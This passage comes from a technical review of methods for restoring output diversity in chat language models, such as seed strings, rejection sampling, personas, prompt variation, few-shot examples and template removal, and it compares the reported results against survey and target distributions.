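These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Jang and colleagues, who also walked GPT-4o through a sampling algorithm. That prompt, one of ten they tried for drawing from or describing a stated distribution, lowered the mean TV only from 0.52 to 0.48.

The model follows a standard algorithm: it writes out the cumulative probabilities, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and returns the option whose range contains u. For a 70/30 choice, u up to 0.70 means A and anything above means B. The method is sound if u is uniform, but here the model has to choose u itself, and chat models asked for a random number tend to give the same few values.

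On the 70/30 task, GPT-4o's values of u ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.29 for uniform numbers. Because every value was below 0.70, the model answered A in all 200 calls, even though it followed the rule correctly. On two five-way tasks, it mostly gave an answer that didn't match the value of u it had written down.

The two prompts differ in three ways.

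| | Jang and colleagues | Misaki and Akiba |
|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | One number that the model names | A string of many characters |
| Effect of a bias in the source | Passes straight into the answer | Mostly cancels when the model combines the characters |
| Room for reasoning | Sampling runs capped at 50 tokens | Step-by-step reasoning over the whole string |

The source of randomness probably matters most. Misaki and Akiba's direct prompt also asked for reasoning, and GPT-4o still answered tails every time on the 30/70 coin, so reasoning isn't enough by itself. But the model does need enough tokens to reason from a random string to an answer. If the 50-token cap in Jang and colleagues' general setup also applied to their algorithmic prompt, GPT-4o couldn't have worked through the character codes of a long string even if the prompt had asked for one.

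Jang and colleagues conclude that algorithmic prompts can't repair sampling because the model's random numbers are themselves skewed. This holds for prompts that use a single random number as given, but not for a prompt that builds the number from many weakly biased characters. Nobody has published a direct test that gives both prompts to the same model with the same token limit.

### Accepting or rejecting proposed draws

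A related method takes part of the randomness from software. In Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, the starting point is rejection sampling, a classical way to turn draws from an easy distribution Q into draws from a target P. Software draws a candidate x from Q and keeps it with probability

P(x) / (C × Q(x))

where C is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If it rejects the candidate, it draws another.

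For a 70/30 target and a fair coin as Q, C is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The software always keeps an A and keeps a B with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Each round produces an accepted A with probability 0.50 and an accepted B with probability about 0.21, a ratio of 70 to 30.

In verbalized rejection sampling, code still flips the fair coin, but the model accepts or rejects the result. The prompt describes the target and proposal distributions and the candidate in words, and the model reasons before answering T or F. Code repeats this until the model accepts a candidate.

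The model still has to make a random decision, which chat models do badly, but this arrangement reduces the effect of errors. The model should always accept A, and models handle certainties well, so only the decision about B can go wrong. If the model keeps B 33% of the time instead of 43%, A makes up about 75% of the accepted answers, so an error of 10 percentage points in the decision becomes an error of 5 in the result. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the method beats direct sampling for this target if the error in the decision about B is the same size as the error in direct sampling and is below about 43 percentage points.

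It doesn't help when the model always makes the same decision about whether to keep B. The output would be a 50/50 split if the model always kept B, and only A if it never did.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 coins, with the probability of a 1 ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and drew 100 samples for each. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average total variation distance per coin fell from 0.20 with direct sampling to 0.06. Three other models also improved, and in most comparisons the error fell by more than half.

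To find out how much the prompt itself contributed, Xiao and colleagues removed the software's coin and always proposed a 1, adjusting the target so that the correct acceptance rate matched each coin. The average TV was then 0.12, so the prompt accounts for part of the gain even without outside randomness. The model usually got the formula wrong by leaving out the constant C, but when a revised prompt made it include C, the average TV rose to 0.18, nearly as bad as direct sampling. The researchers don't know why the wrong calculation helps, and they attribute most of the full method's gain to the algorithm.

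Lengthening the reasoning before a direct answer, from none to about 500 words, helped Llama slightly. It brought no consistent improvement for GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen2.5, and sometimes the error grew. This agrees with the seed-string results, where reasoning helped when the model had a random string to work with.

### Seeds from outside the model

The user's program can also generate a new random string for each call and put it in the prompt, so the model only has to convert the string into an answer. This removes the risk that the model writes a patterned string, such as one that starts with 7, and produces varied answers even at temperature zero.

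Models can generally convert supplied seeds into draws from a target distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models did this even though they couldn't sample from the distribution directly. In Misaki and Akiba's tests on NoveltyBench, supplying a 24-character string increased variety nearly 90% as much as having the model write its own, and the supplied string did better on product recommendations. It was less accurate than the model's own string on stated targets with unequal probabilities. Misaki and Akiba suggest that a model writes strings of a length and type that are easier for it to manipulate.

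Giving DeepSeek-R1 a random-number tool worked less well than either kind of string, mostly because the model got the tool's name or arguments wrong. This reflects one model's difficulty with unfamiliar tools, so it is weak evidence about models that call tools reliably.

Random words can also serve as seeds, but they affect the output through their meaning. Including the word "lighthouse" in a prompt, for example, makes a story more likely to involve the sea. The stories will differ from call to call, but their subjects will depend on the word list the user draws from. A random string has no subject, so it shouldn't bias the content as long as the model treats it purely as a number.

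### A seed doesn't contain a distribution

A seed supplies randomness, but the probabilities have to come from somewhere else. In the 70/30 example, the string determined which remainder came up, and the user's request determined that seven remainders meant A and three meant B.

A request such as "Name a US state" doesn't specify any probabilities. A model could number the 50 states and use the string to pick one, which would give every state an equal chance. To match the base model, the chat model would have to estimate how often the base model names each state. It could write down these estimates and use the string to draw from them, but the result would be only as accurate as the estimates, as in verbalized sampling. For open-ended requests, the model also has to invent the options, and Baldelli and colleagues note that a random number generator can't take over a task whose valid answers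 nobody can list in advance.

Faithful coin flips are therefore no evidence that a prompt has recovered the base model's probabilities, and may even be evidence that the outputs depart from them. Jang and colleagues found that base models also miss stated targets, so a chat model that uses a seed string to hit one almost exactly is matching the target better than a base model would. Neither Misaki and Akiba nor Xiao and colleagues compared their outputs with samples from a base model. Their targets were stated probabilities, and NoveltyBench counts different answers without accounting for how often each one should appear.

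## Personas and varied wording

Persona prompting is meant to draw the probabilities from a population of imagined speakers, since a seed string can't supply them. In each call, the user describes a different person, such as a 45-year-old college graduate who leans Republican, and asks the model to answer as that person would. Varied wording works similarly, but the question's presentation changes between calls instead of the persona.

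### A mixture of speakers

Let w(z) be the share of calls that use persona z. The overall distribution of answers to a question q is then a weighted sum, which statisticians call a mixture:

p(a | q) = Σ w(z) × p(a | q, z)

The weights on the personas and the answer distribution for each persona both have to be right. Each answer distribution should usually be broad, because a short description fits many people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that two runs with the same description may produce conflicting details without any error, since each run in effect samples a different person.

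A collapsed chat model doesn't reproduce the variation in answers within each persona. Suppose a population has two equally common types of people, who say yes to a question 60% and 70% of the time, so the correct total is 65%. If the model always gives each persona's more likely answer, both personas always say yes and the total is 100%. Adding more personas with yes rates above 50% wouldn't change that.

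Opposite errors can also cancel in the total. If the two types say yes 30% and 70% of the time, the correct total is 50%. After collapse, one persona always says no and the other always says yes, so the total is still 50%. But a researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40. Calling the same persona repeatedly would expose the problem.

### Simulated survey samples

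Persona prompting for surveys goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), who introduced "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. They created short first-person backstories for respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, using each person's race, gender, age, ideology, party and other answers. GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, then continued each backstory from a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for".

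Argyle and colleagues used backstories to replace GPT-3's implicit mix of speakers, which reflects who writes on the internet, with a nationally representative one. This corrects the speaker weights, w(z), but the model still determines p(a | q, z), the probability that speaker z gives answer a to question q.

The simulated Republican share of the two-party vote was 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the real respondents. It was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. To compare individuals, the researchers converted each probability into a vote using a cutoff of 0.50. These votes matched the respondents' own in 85% to 89% of cases. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned toward neither party.

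The cutoff turns a 60% chance into a certain yes, just as collapse does, so the agreement rates don't show whether the probabilities within each persona were right. Voting is also an unusually easy case, because party and ideology nearly determine how most people vote.

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regressions to measure how much of the variance in people's answers is explained by the facts a persona would typically include. The figure was 72% for the 2012 presidential vote, but at most 10.6% for ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness.

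These percentages indicate how much damage collapse can do. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), which splits into variance between personas and variance within them. For the 60% and 70% personas, the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, of which 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 1%, is between personas. The table adds a third invented pair that resembles strong partisans.

| Correct yes rates | Variance explained by persona | Correct total | Total after collapse | Average error per persona |
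|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 1% | 65% | 100% | 35 points |
| 30% and 70% | 16% | 50% | 50% | 30 points |
| 5% and 95% | 81% | 50% | 50% | 5 points |

When personas explain little, most of the disagreement is among people who fit the same description, and a collapsed model reproduces none of it. In the rating datasets, some of the remaining variance comes from differences between the texts, but Hu and Collier found that text and persona together left roughly 25% to 70% of the variance unexplained.

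Hu and Collier also tested persona prompting on 600 respondents and 21 questions from the 2012 election survey. Tulu 2, a 70-billion-parameter chat model and one of the best they tested, captured 81% of the variance that a regression on the same facts could explain. Where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often captured almost none. They conclude that persona prompting may be enough for users who only want variety, but that simulations of human behaviour need checking against human data.

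### One hundred personas, one hundred questions

Argyle and colleagues used a base model, while later simulations mostly use chat models. Jang and colleagues tested how that change affects the method. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, each as 100 different personas. The questions had five-point answer scales and came from OpinionQA, a benchmark built from Pew Research Center surveys. Each persona had a race, sex, age, education, income and party, in combinations sampled from a Pew survey.

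To measure how much a single persona's answers varied, five personas each answered the same 20 questions 50 times. In 57 of the 100 persona-question pairings, the answer never changed. In 80, one answer made up more than 90% of the responses. The average entropy was 0.145 nats, or 9% of the maximum for five options.

The pooled persona answers differed from the Pew results by a mean total variation distance of 0.46. A single call without personas that asked for the share of the public choosing each option reduced this to 0.22, so the chat model described the distribution better than it sampled from it. Even on the 25 questions where its descriptions were least accurate, they were closer to the Pew results than the personas were, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

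The personas might have been poorly chosen, so Jang and colleagues drew a new set for each question from the people who had answered it, using the survey's weights. The TV was 0.48, slightly worse than before, though the difference could be due to chance. Weighting the personas better can't fix the combined distribution when the distribution of answers for each persona has collapsed.

### Prompt-Perturbed Argyle

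Some applications need a separate answer from every simulated person, so a single description of the whole population won't do. For these, Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, which keeps the personas but varies three features of the prompt at random on each call:

- the order of the answer options (ascending, descending or one of two shuffled orders)
- the phrasing of the question (direct, "on a scale of 1 to 5", or in the third person)
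- the position of the persona (in the system message, in the user's message, or in the user's message with a brief recap)

There are 36 combinations. The method still makes one call per persona, so it needs no more calls than the original. The table gives the mean total variation distance (TV) from the Pew results on the same 100 questions. The last column leaves out some questions for Llama and Qwen2.5 because those models didn't always return a usable distribution.

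| Model | Personas, fixed prompt | Personas, varied prompt | Description in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

On a subset of 13 questions, varying only the phrasing reduced GPT-4o's TV by 0.059, nearly as much as varying only the option order. Varying both reduced it by 0.105, and also varying the persona reduced it by only another 0.001. The method also helped when the personas matched each question's respondents, lowering GPT-4o's TV from 0.48 to 0.39.

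Gains were less reliable on 24 questions with two to four options. All three open models improved on average, but only Qwen3's improvement was clearly larger than chance. Qwen2.5 got worse on the two-option questions, going from 0.15 to 0.22.

Rewording the prompt can also make answers more varied when there are no options to reorder. Jang and colleagues asked four open chat models for open-ended answers, such as an occupation or a main source of news, and used one of ten paraphrases for each call. Entropy rose by 0.98 nats on average. It rose most for the prompts whose answers had varied least. For example, the entropy of Qwen3's answers about city of residence went from 0.38 to 2.37 nats. Where answers were already varied, paraphrasing sometimes reduced entropy. The experiment measured only spread, so it doesn't show whether the occupations or cities came up at realistic rates.

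### Is the extra variation informative?

Jang and colleagues examined the source of the improvement on 20 questions. For each one, they measured how much the varied prompt raised the entropy of a persona's repeated answers and how much it lowered the TV. A regression gave

reduction in TV = constant + 0.27 × (increase in entropy) − 0.08 × (entropy of the Pew answers)

The first coefficient had a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.39, while the second was indistinguishable from zero. On average, the varied prompt added 0.42 nats and lowered the total variation distance (TV) by 0.11. A control that changed only whitespace, punctuation and an opening phrase added 0.003 nats and brought no improvement, so trivial edits to the prompt aren't enough. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added 0.07 nats and lowered the TV by 0.015, a similar reduction per nat.

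The regression links the gains to spread, but nearly any spread helps a collapsed model. If the public splits 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% over five options, a model that always gives the most popular answer has a TV of 0.70, while one that picks uniformly at random has a TV of 0.15.

Varying the option order can produce answers that look like blind guessing, because a model that always picks the first option will pick every option equally often across all possible orders. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found a substantial bias linked to the label A in all of them. Averaged over answer orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. Real answers range from nearly even, for a person's sex, to very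 lopsided, for whether someone has given birth in the past year. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census results than to equal shares.

Jang and colleagues ran three tests to see whether their added variation was more than noise.

The first test compared Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning personas on 50 questions. Their answers differed significantly on 27 questions with the fixed prompt and on 33 with the varied prompt. Noise that affected both groups alike would tend to blur such differences. The second test compared the party gap on each of 25 questions with the gap in the Pew data. With the varied prompt, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the gap matched the Pew data in direction on 19 questions instead of 16.

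For the third, they checked whether the pooled answers moved towards the distribution the same model gives when asked to describe public opinion. The distance between Qwen3's pooled answers and its description fell from 0.51 to 0.29, ending below their distance from equal shares (0.36). Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

Random answers can also pass this last test. Suppose a model always gives the first of five options but describes the public as 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Replacing half of its answers with random guesses gives shares of 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The distance from the description falls from 0.60 to 0.25, which is less than the 0.40 distance from equal shares. Random answers are less likely to pass the two party tests, but those tests depend on a handful of questions changing sides. They are modest evidence that some of the variation reflects what the model associates with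 each persona. A stronger control would mix random answers into the fixed-prompt results until the entropy matched, then compare the TV. Jang and colleagues do not establish why a new order or phrasing changes an otherwise fixed answer.

### Personas for open-ended writing

Personas used to generate varied ideas don't need to represent anyone. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave sets of personas to Gemma 4, Google's open 31-billion-parameter chat model, and asked it for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a tin can. Random personas from an existing collection increased the semantic spread of the ideas by only 8.7%. Personas the researchers evolved to differ from one another increased it by 78.8%, with a 5% drop in rated usefulness.

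To evolve the personas, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most isolated ones in the pool, and software kept the rewrites that landed far from the others. By the researchers' measure, the final set of five covered only 0.2% of the original pool, while a random five covered 59%. Personas chosen for wide variety therefore tend to be outliers, so a faithful mixture needs a different set, with ordinary people in their proper proportions.

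On a set of open-ended chat requests, the average similarity between answers fell from 0.946 without personas to 0.864 with random personas and 0.798 with evolved ones. On the object task, a prompt written to encourage creativity produced about twice as much spread as the evolved personas, but it also reduced usefulness more. Combining the two increased the spread by a further 19%.

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, found that personas made the vocabulary of generated text more varied, especially with larger models. They found no noticeable benefit from fine-grained detail over coarse descriptions, so longer descriptions may not be worth writing.

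Personas that a chat model writes can also be collapsed. For *Synonymix* (2026), a model wrote life stories for simulated people. The facts differed, but the structure and style were very similar, and several stories mentioned a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor. Verbalized sampling didn't remove these repeated details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that improvised methods of generating personas lead to systematic biases in the simulations that use them. These biases come from errors in the weights of the mixture formula, and would remain even if every persona answered perfectly.

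### Human opinion is a different target from the base model

The survey experiments measure distance from human answers, which isn't the same as distance from the base model. Kang and colleagues treat a base model as a mixture over all the speakers who might have produced the text so far. In their account, pretraining pulls this mixture towards the training corpus. The mixture would match human behaviour if training converged, the data were sufficient and the corpus represented people fairly.

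Argyle and colleagues replaced GPT-3's implicit weights because they assumed that the last condition fails. If a base model's text comes disproportionately from young men, a representative set of personas moves the answers towards the public's and away from the base model's. Matching the base model would require estimating its implicit weights and keeping them, including their biases.

Base models resemble people more than chat models do on some tasks but not on others. Kang and colleagues had seven pairs of models continue conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chat logs. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the chat models predicted human replies much less well than their own. But on the multiple-choice census questions, base models divided their answers almost evenly among the options, no matter how lopsided the real answers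 were. In Hu and Collier's survey test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model also used personas less effectively than the chat models of its size.

The choice of model can also affect the results more than the choice of persona. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models write travel probabilities for 300 US airports, with personas that combined five age groups and four education levels. Changing the persona or other parts of the prompt shifted the results by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.13 to 0.33, while switching between Llama models of different sizes shifted them by 0.36 to 0.50. If the personas were eliciting real human preferences, models of different sizes should have agreed more closely.

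Jang and colleagues' main result is that Prompt-Perturbed Argyle brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of Pew's respondents. Without samples from GPT-4o's base model, nobody can tell whether the method also brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the base model's.

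## Few-shot examples and text-continuation framing

A persona prompt describes the source that answers should come from, while a few-shot prompt puts examples of that source's output before the request. Text-continuation framing, also called document framing, presents the task as an unfinished document and may remove the chat formatting around it. Few-shot examples and text-continuation framing both make the input look more like pretraining text.

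A few-shot prompt for a US state might list Texas, Ohio, Florida and Texas again, then end with a request for one more. A document prompt might be a shipping form that breaks off after "State:".

### Inferring the source from its output

Examples can work because they are evidence about where the next answer comes from. If s is a possible source, such as a list of customers' home states or an alphabetical list, the ideal prediction is

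p(y | examples) = Σ p(s | examples) × p(y | s)

Each example raises the weight of the sources that would probably have produced it. This is the same persona mixture as before, but here the examples set the weights.

A biased coin makes the ideal calculation easy. Suppose the model's initial belief about the coin is worth a imaginary heads and b imaginary tails. After n real flips, of which h are heads, the probability of heads on the next flip should be

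(a + h) / (a + b + n)

The table applies this formula to a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time. The even belief is based on one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. The other two beliefs both start at 70% heads, but one is based on 2 imaginary flips and the other on 100.

| Flips shown | Heads among them | Even belief | 70% heads, worth 2 flips | 70% heads, worth 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
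| 0 | 0 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 1 | 29% | 34% | 68% |
| 20 | 4 | 23% | 25% | 62% |
| 100 | 20 | 21% | 21% | 45% |

Twenty coin flips outweigh a weak prior about the coin's bias, but not a strong one. How well few-shot prompting works therefore depends on how strong a prior the model has from post-training.

### Coin flips in practice

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared open models with this ideal in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from the models, using 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". With no example flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, the base models' probability of heads mostly stayed at about 60% to 80%. The stated bias had more effect on the chat models, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

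Showing the models example coin flips worked better than stating the coin's bias. For both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, three example flips greatly reduced the total variation distance (TV) from the target, and more flips reduced it further, though even 100 didn't bring it to zero. In a similar test with dice, base and chat models both improved with more examples, but the base models generally improved more and ended up closer to the target.

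Gupta and colleagues blame the remaining errors mainly on poor initial beliefs. That doesn't fit the pattern very well, since a belief weak enough to shift after three flips should be almost irrelevant after 100. Forgetting may be a better explanation, and another of their experiments measured it. They showed the models 50 flips from a coin with 75% heads, then 50 from a coin with 25% heads, and fitted a discount factor γ. Before each new flip, the accumulated counts of heads and tails shrink by this factor:

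heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads, or + 0 if it is tails

The tails count follows the same rule. At γ = 1, every flip counts equally. At lower values, the latest flip's share of the total weight approaches 1 − γ as flips accumulate.

| Model | γ, base | γ, chat | Weight of latest flip, base | Weight of latest flip, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 12% | 53% |
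| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 51% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 31% | 9% |

Post-training made two of the three models depend more on recent flips and made the third, Mistral, depend on them less. Some discounting of older flips was sensible here because the coin changed. But if the Llama models discount older flips just as steeply when the coin doesn't change, their estimates for a coin with 20% heads will typically be off by about 24 percentage points for the chat model and about 10 for the base model, however many flips they see.

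Reshuffling the examples before each call should reduce this problem. Each call's probability would still follow the last few flips, but those flips would vary between calls and, on average, match the full set of examples. In the extreme case, the model would copy the last example, and the answers would have the right frequencies only because the shuffling software had picked them at random from the user's list.

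*BayesBench* (2026) presents coin flips in a conversation, one per turn, and asks the model to predict the next. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Asking for a prediction may encourage this overconfidence, since the best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A prompt meant to produce faithful samples should instead ask for another draw from the same source.

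### How examples narrow or distort the answers

Examples of open-ended text can narrow a model's output more than the user intends. Three short puns about coffee, meant as examples of jokes in general, are also consistent with a source that contains only short puns about coffee. If the model infers the narrower source, it will leave out anecdotes and satire, even if its base model would have produced them often. The model may also copy names or sentence patterns from the examples.

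A small set of examples can also misrepresent the source's frequencies. Ten random draws from a source that is 70% A and 30% B contain seven As on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If every call uses the same ten examples, a model that matches their frequencies perfectly will reproduce their error every time. Drawing new examples for each call averages out the error.

The main difficulty in using few-shot examples to match the base model is where the examples come from. Examples from survey respondents or web pages steer the chat model towards the distributions of those sources. Examples written by the chat model probably share its reduced diversity. Only examples from the base model provide information about the right distribution, and someone who can get many of those has little need to imitate the base model with a chat model.

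### Does post-training weaken the response to examples?

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two uses of examples. One is to draw out an ability the model already has, such as translation. The other, which they call in-context steerability, is to make the model override its priors and adjust its probabilities to new information, such as one survey respondent's past answers.

Sorensen and colleagues tested both uses on base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On steerability tasks, the chat version was significantly less accurate than the base version in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting a person's preferences among chatbot replies, which is close to what post-training teaches. On tests of general abilities, the chat versions did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. The chat format alone can't account for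 the losses, because the researchers tried each chat model with the base model's prompt and two chat-style prompts, and reported the best result.

Accuracy understates the damage because it depends only on the model's top answer. The table shows results for predicting a person's answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 of that person's other answers. The last two columns give the geometric mean of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer, calculated from the average loss.

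| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Probability of actual answer, base | Probability of actual answer, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

The Gemma and Qwen chat models picked the right answer almost as often as their base models. But when they were wrong, they had usually given the right answer very little probability. This matters a great deal to someone who wants realistic draws, though little to someone who only wants one best guess.

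Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for examples to override, like the 100-flip belief in the coin table. They also suggest that post-training may focus too heavily on tasks with one right answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Few-shot examples still increase variety. On 22 tasks that each have many checkable answers, Sorensen and colleagues counted the distinct valid answers in 100 attempts and averaged the counts across the three model families.

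| Prompt | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

Three examples nearly doubled the number of distinct valid answers the chat models produced. The base models gained far more, mostly because fewer than 20% of their answers were valid without examples. With the same examples, the chat models produced only about half as many distinct valid answers as the base models, so the examples recovered at most part of the variety.

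### Examples of a stated distribution

Few-shot examples barely helped GPT-4o when Jang and colleagues tested them as one of ten prompts. They put 20 shuffled examples in the target proportions before each request, and the mean TV fell only from 0.52 to 0.50.

| Target | TV without examples | TV with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1 to 5 | 0.743 | 0.650 |
| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.485 |
| 70/30 choice | 0.300 | 0.300 |
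| Two-peaked, five options | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Uneven, five options | 0.500 | 0.460 |

For the 70/30 choice, an ideal Bayesian updater with a uniform prior would answer A with probability 15/22, or 68%, after seeing 14 As and 6 Bs, for a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.02. GPT-4o's TV was 0.300, the same as that of a model that always answers A.

These results may differ from Gupta and colleagues' because they tested open models that are probably much smaller than GPT-4o. The format also differed, because Gupta and colleagues began a sentence in each chat model's reply and had the model complete it, whereas GPT-4o started a new reply to a request. Neither experiment tested both formats on the same model, so the results don't show which difference matters.

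Misaki and Akiba compared seed strings with few-shot prompts on DeepSeek-R1. The few-shot prompts contained 3, 10 or 50 examples drawn from the target distribution, either fixed or redrawn for each call, and the number of options ranged from 2 to 64. The seed string beat the few-shot prompts throughout. The strongest alternative to the seed string was a set of 50 paraphrases with the options in random order.

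Few-shot prompts are at a disadvantage when there are many options, because the examples usually leave some out. With 64 equally likely options, 50 random examples show only about 35 of them on average, and 10 examples show at most 10. The model has to get the remaining probabilities from the instructions or from its prior. If the instructions state the distribution exactly, the examples add no information about it and can only help the model follow them.

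### Removing the chat template

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models instructions with and without their chat templates, on nine tasks at a temperature of 1.0. The models' output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons.

The table shows three of the tasks, with the template score before the arrow and the bare-instruction score after it. For explanations and stories, the score is the average distance in meaning between ten responses to the same prompt. For book recommendations, it is based on the entropy of the recommended titles, so the last column isn't comparable with the others.

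| Model | Explanations | Short stories | Book recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.14 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.38 | 1.49 → 4.03 |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.56 | 4.45 → 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.37 | 4.30 → 4.09 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 2.29 → 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.26 → 0.37 | 2.61 → 4.34 |

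Yun and colleagues tried two intermediate formats to find out which part of the template matters. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones while keeping the layout increased variety only modestly. Removing the markers but keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased it further, though it stayed well below the level reached with the bare instruction. The layout of a conversation therefore seems to be enough to trigger much of the chat behaviour.

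Asking for creativity inside the template was an unreliable substitute for removing the template. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the request raised the score for news topics from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the bare instruction's 1.68. For short stories, the score rose only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction, and for book recommendations it fell from 2.15 to 0.95. Raising the temperature also added less variety with the template than without it.

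Some of the extra variety may be useless, because a model given a bare instruction may continue it with more instructions or drift off the task. Such text would raise a diversity score based on distance in meaning. Sorensen and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only valid answers, but Yun and colleagues scored all the output.

The quality tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model fine-tuned on chat data and compared the same weights with and without the chat template. Dropping the template lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 39% to 24% and the score for following precise instructions from 31% to 16%. It raised the score on a coding benchmark from 16% to 30%, perhaps because those prompts already look like unfinished code files.

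More variety also doesn't mean a closer match to the base model, and Yun and colleagues didn't compare the variety of the output with the base model's. The nearest evidence comes from Jang and colleagues, who compared formats on stated distributions. The base model's format brought Qwen2.5's chat version only part of the way back toward the base model and barely changed OLMo-2.

### Using a real base model

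*BARE* (2025), short for Base-Refine, uses a base model to write varied drafts from a few examples and a chat model to improve them. Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest why both models are useful. Given four example chats, the Gemma base model produced more distinct usable replies to open-ended requests than the chat model did, but people judged just over 40% of the base model's replies valid.

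Refinement can change the frequencies, though. Suppose 60% of the drafts name a valid state, a fifth of those name California, and the chat model replaces every invalid draft with California. California's share of valid answers then rises from 20% to 52%. Discarding the invalid drafts would keep the base model's proportions among valid answers. Refinement is therefore better suited to producing varied training data than to matching a distribution.

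### What each option requires

Few-shot prompts work through any chat interface, but several of the other options need more control over the input.

| Option | Access required |
|---|---|
| Examples in the message, fixed or redrawn for each call | Ordinary chat interface |
| Unfinished document in the message | Ordinary chat interface, but the template remains |
| Unfinished sentence at the start of the model's reply | Interface that lets the user begin the reply, or the model's weights |
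| Bare instruction or document without the template | Raw text input, usually through the model's weights |
| Base-model drafts with chat-model refinement | A base model as well as a chat model |

A user who types a document into a chat window changes only the text inside the chat template. This probably recovers less of the base model's output distribution than removing the template does, because the plain words "user" and "assistant" were enough to reduce variety in Yun and colleagues' tests.

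## Why a prompt can restore variety that training removed

If a new prompt restores variety without retraining, the weights must still be able to produce it, and the loss of variety must depend on what the prompt requests. The clearest evidence of this dependence is the describe-sample gap, in which a chat model can often state a distribution accurately in one reply but still fail to sample from it over repeated calls.

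### Ten prompts for the same five distributions

Jang and colleagues measured the gap by giving GPT-4o ten prompts for each of five targets: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven five-way choices. Eight prompts asked for one draw per call, with 200 calls per target. The other two asked for the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of 20 values or as probabilities in JSON, from which software drew 200 answers.

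| Prompt | Reply | Mean TV from target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | One draw | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's own skewed frequencies | One draw | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions | One draw | 0.48 |
| Third-person wording | One draw | 0.50 |
| Warning about mode collapse | One draw | 0.52 |
| Twenty examples | One draw | 0.50 |
| Reasoning steps to apply silently | One draw | 0.43 |
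| Explicit sampling algorithm | One draw | 0.48 |
| List of 20 values | Whole distribution | 0.03 |
| Probabilities in JSON | Whole distribution | 0.03 |

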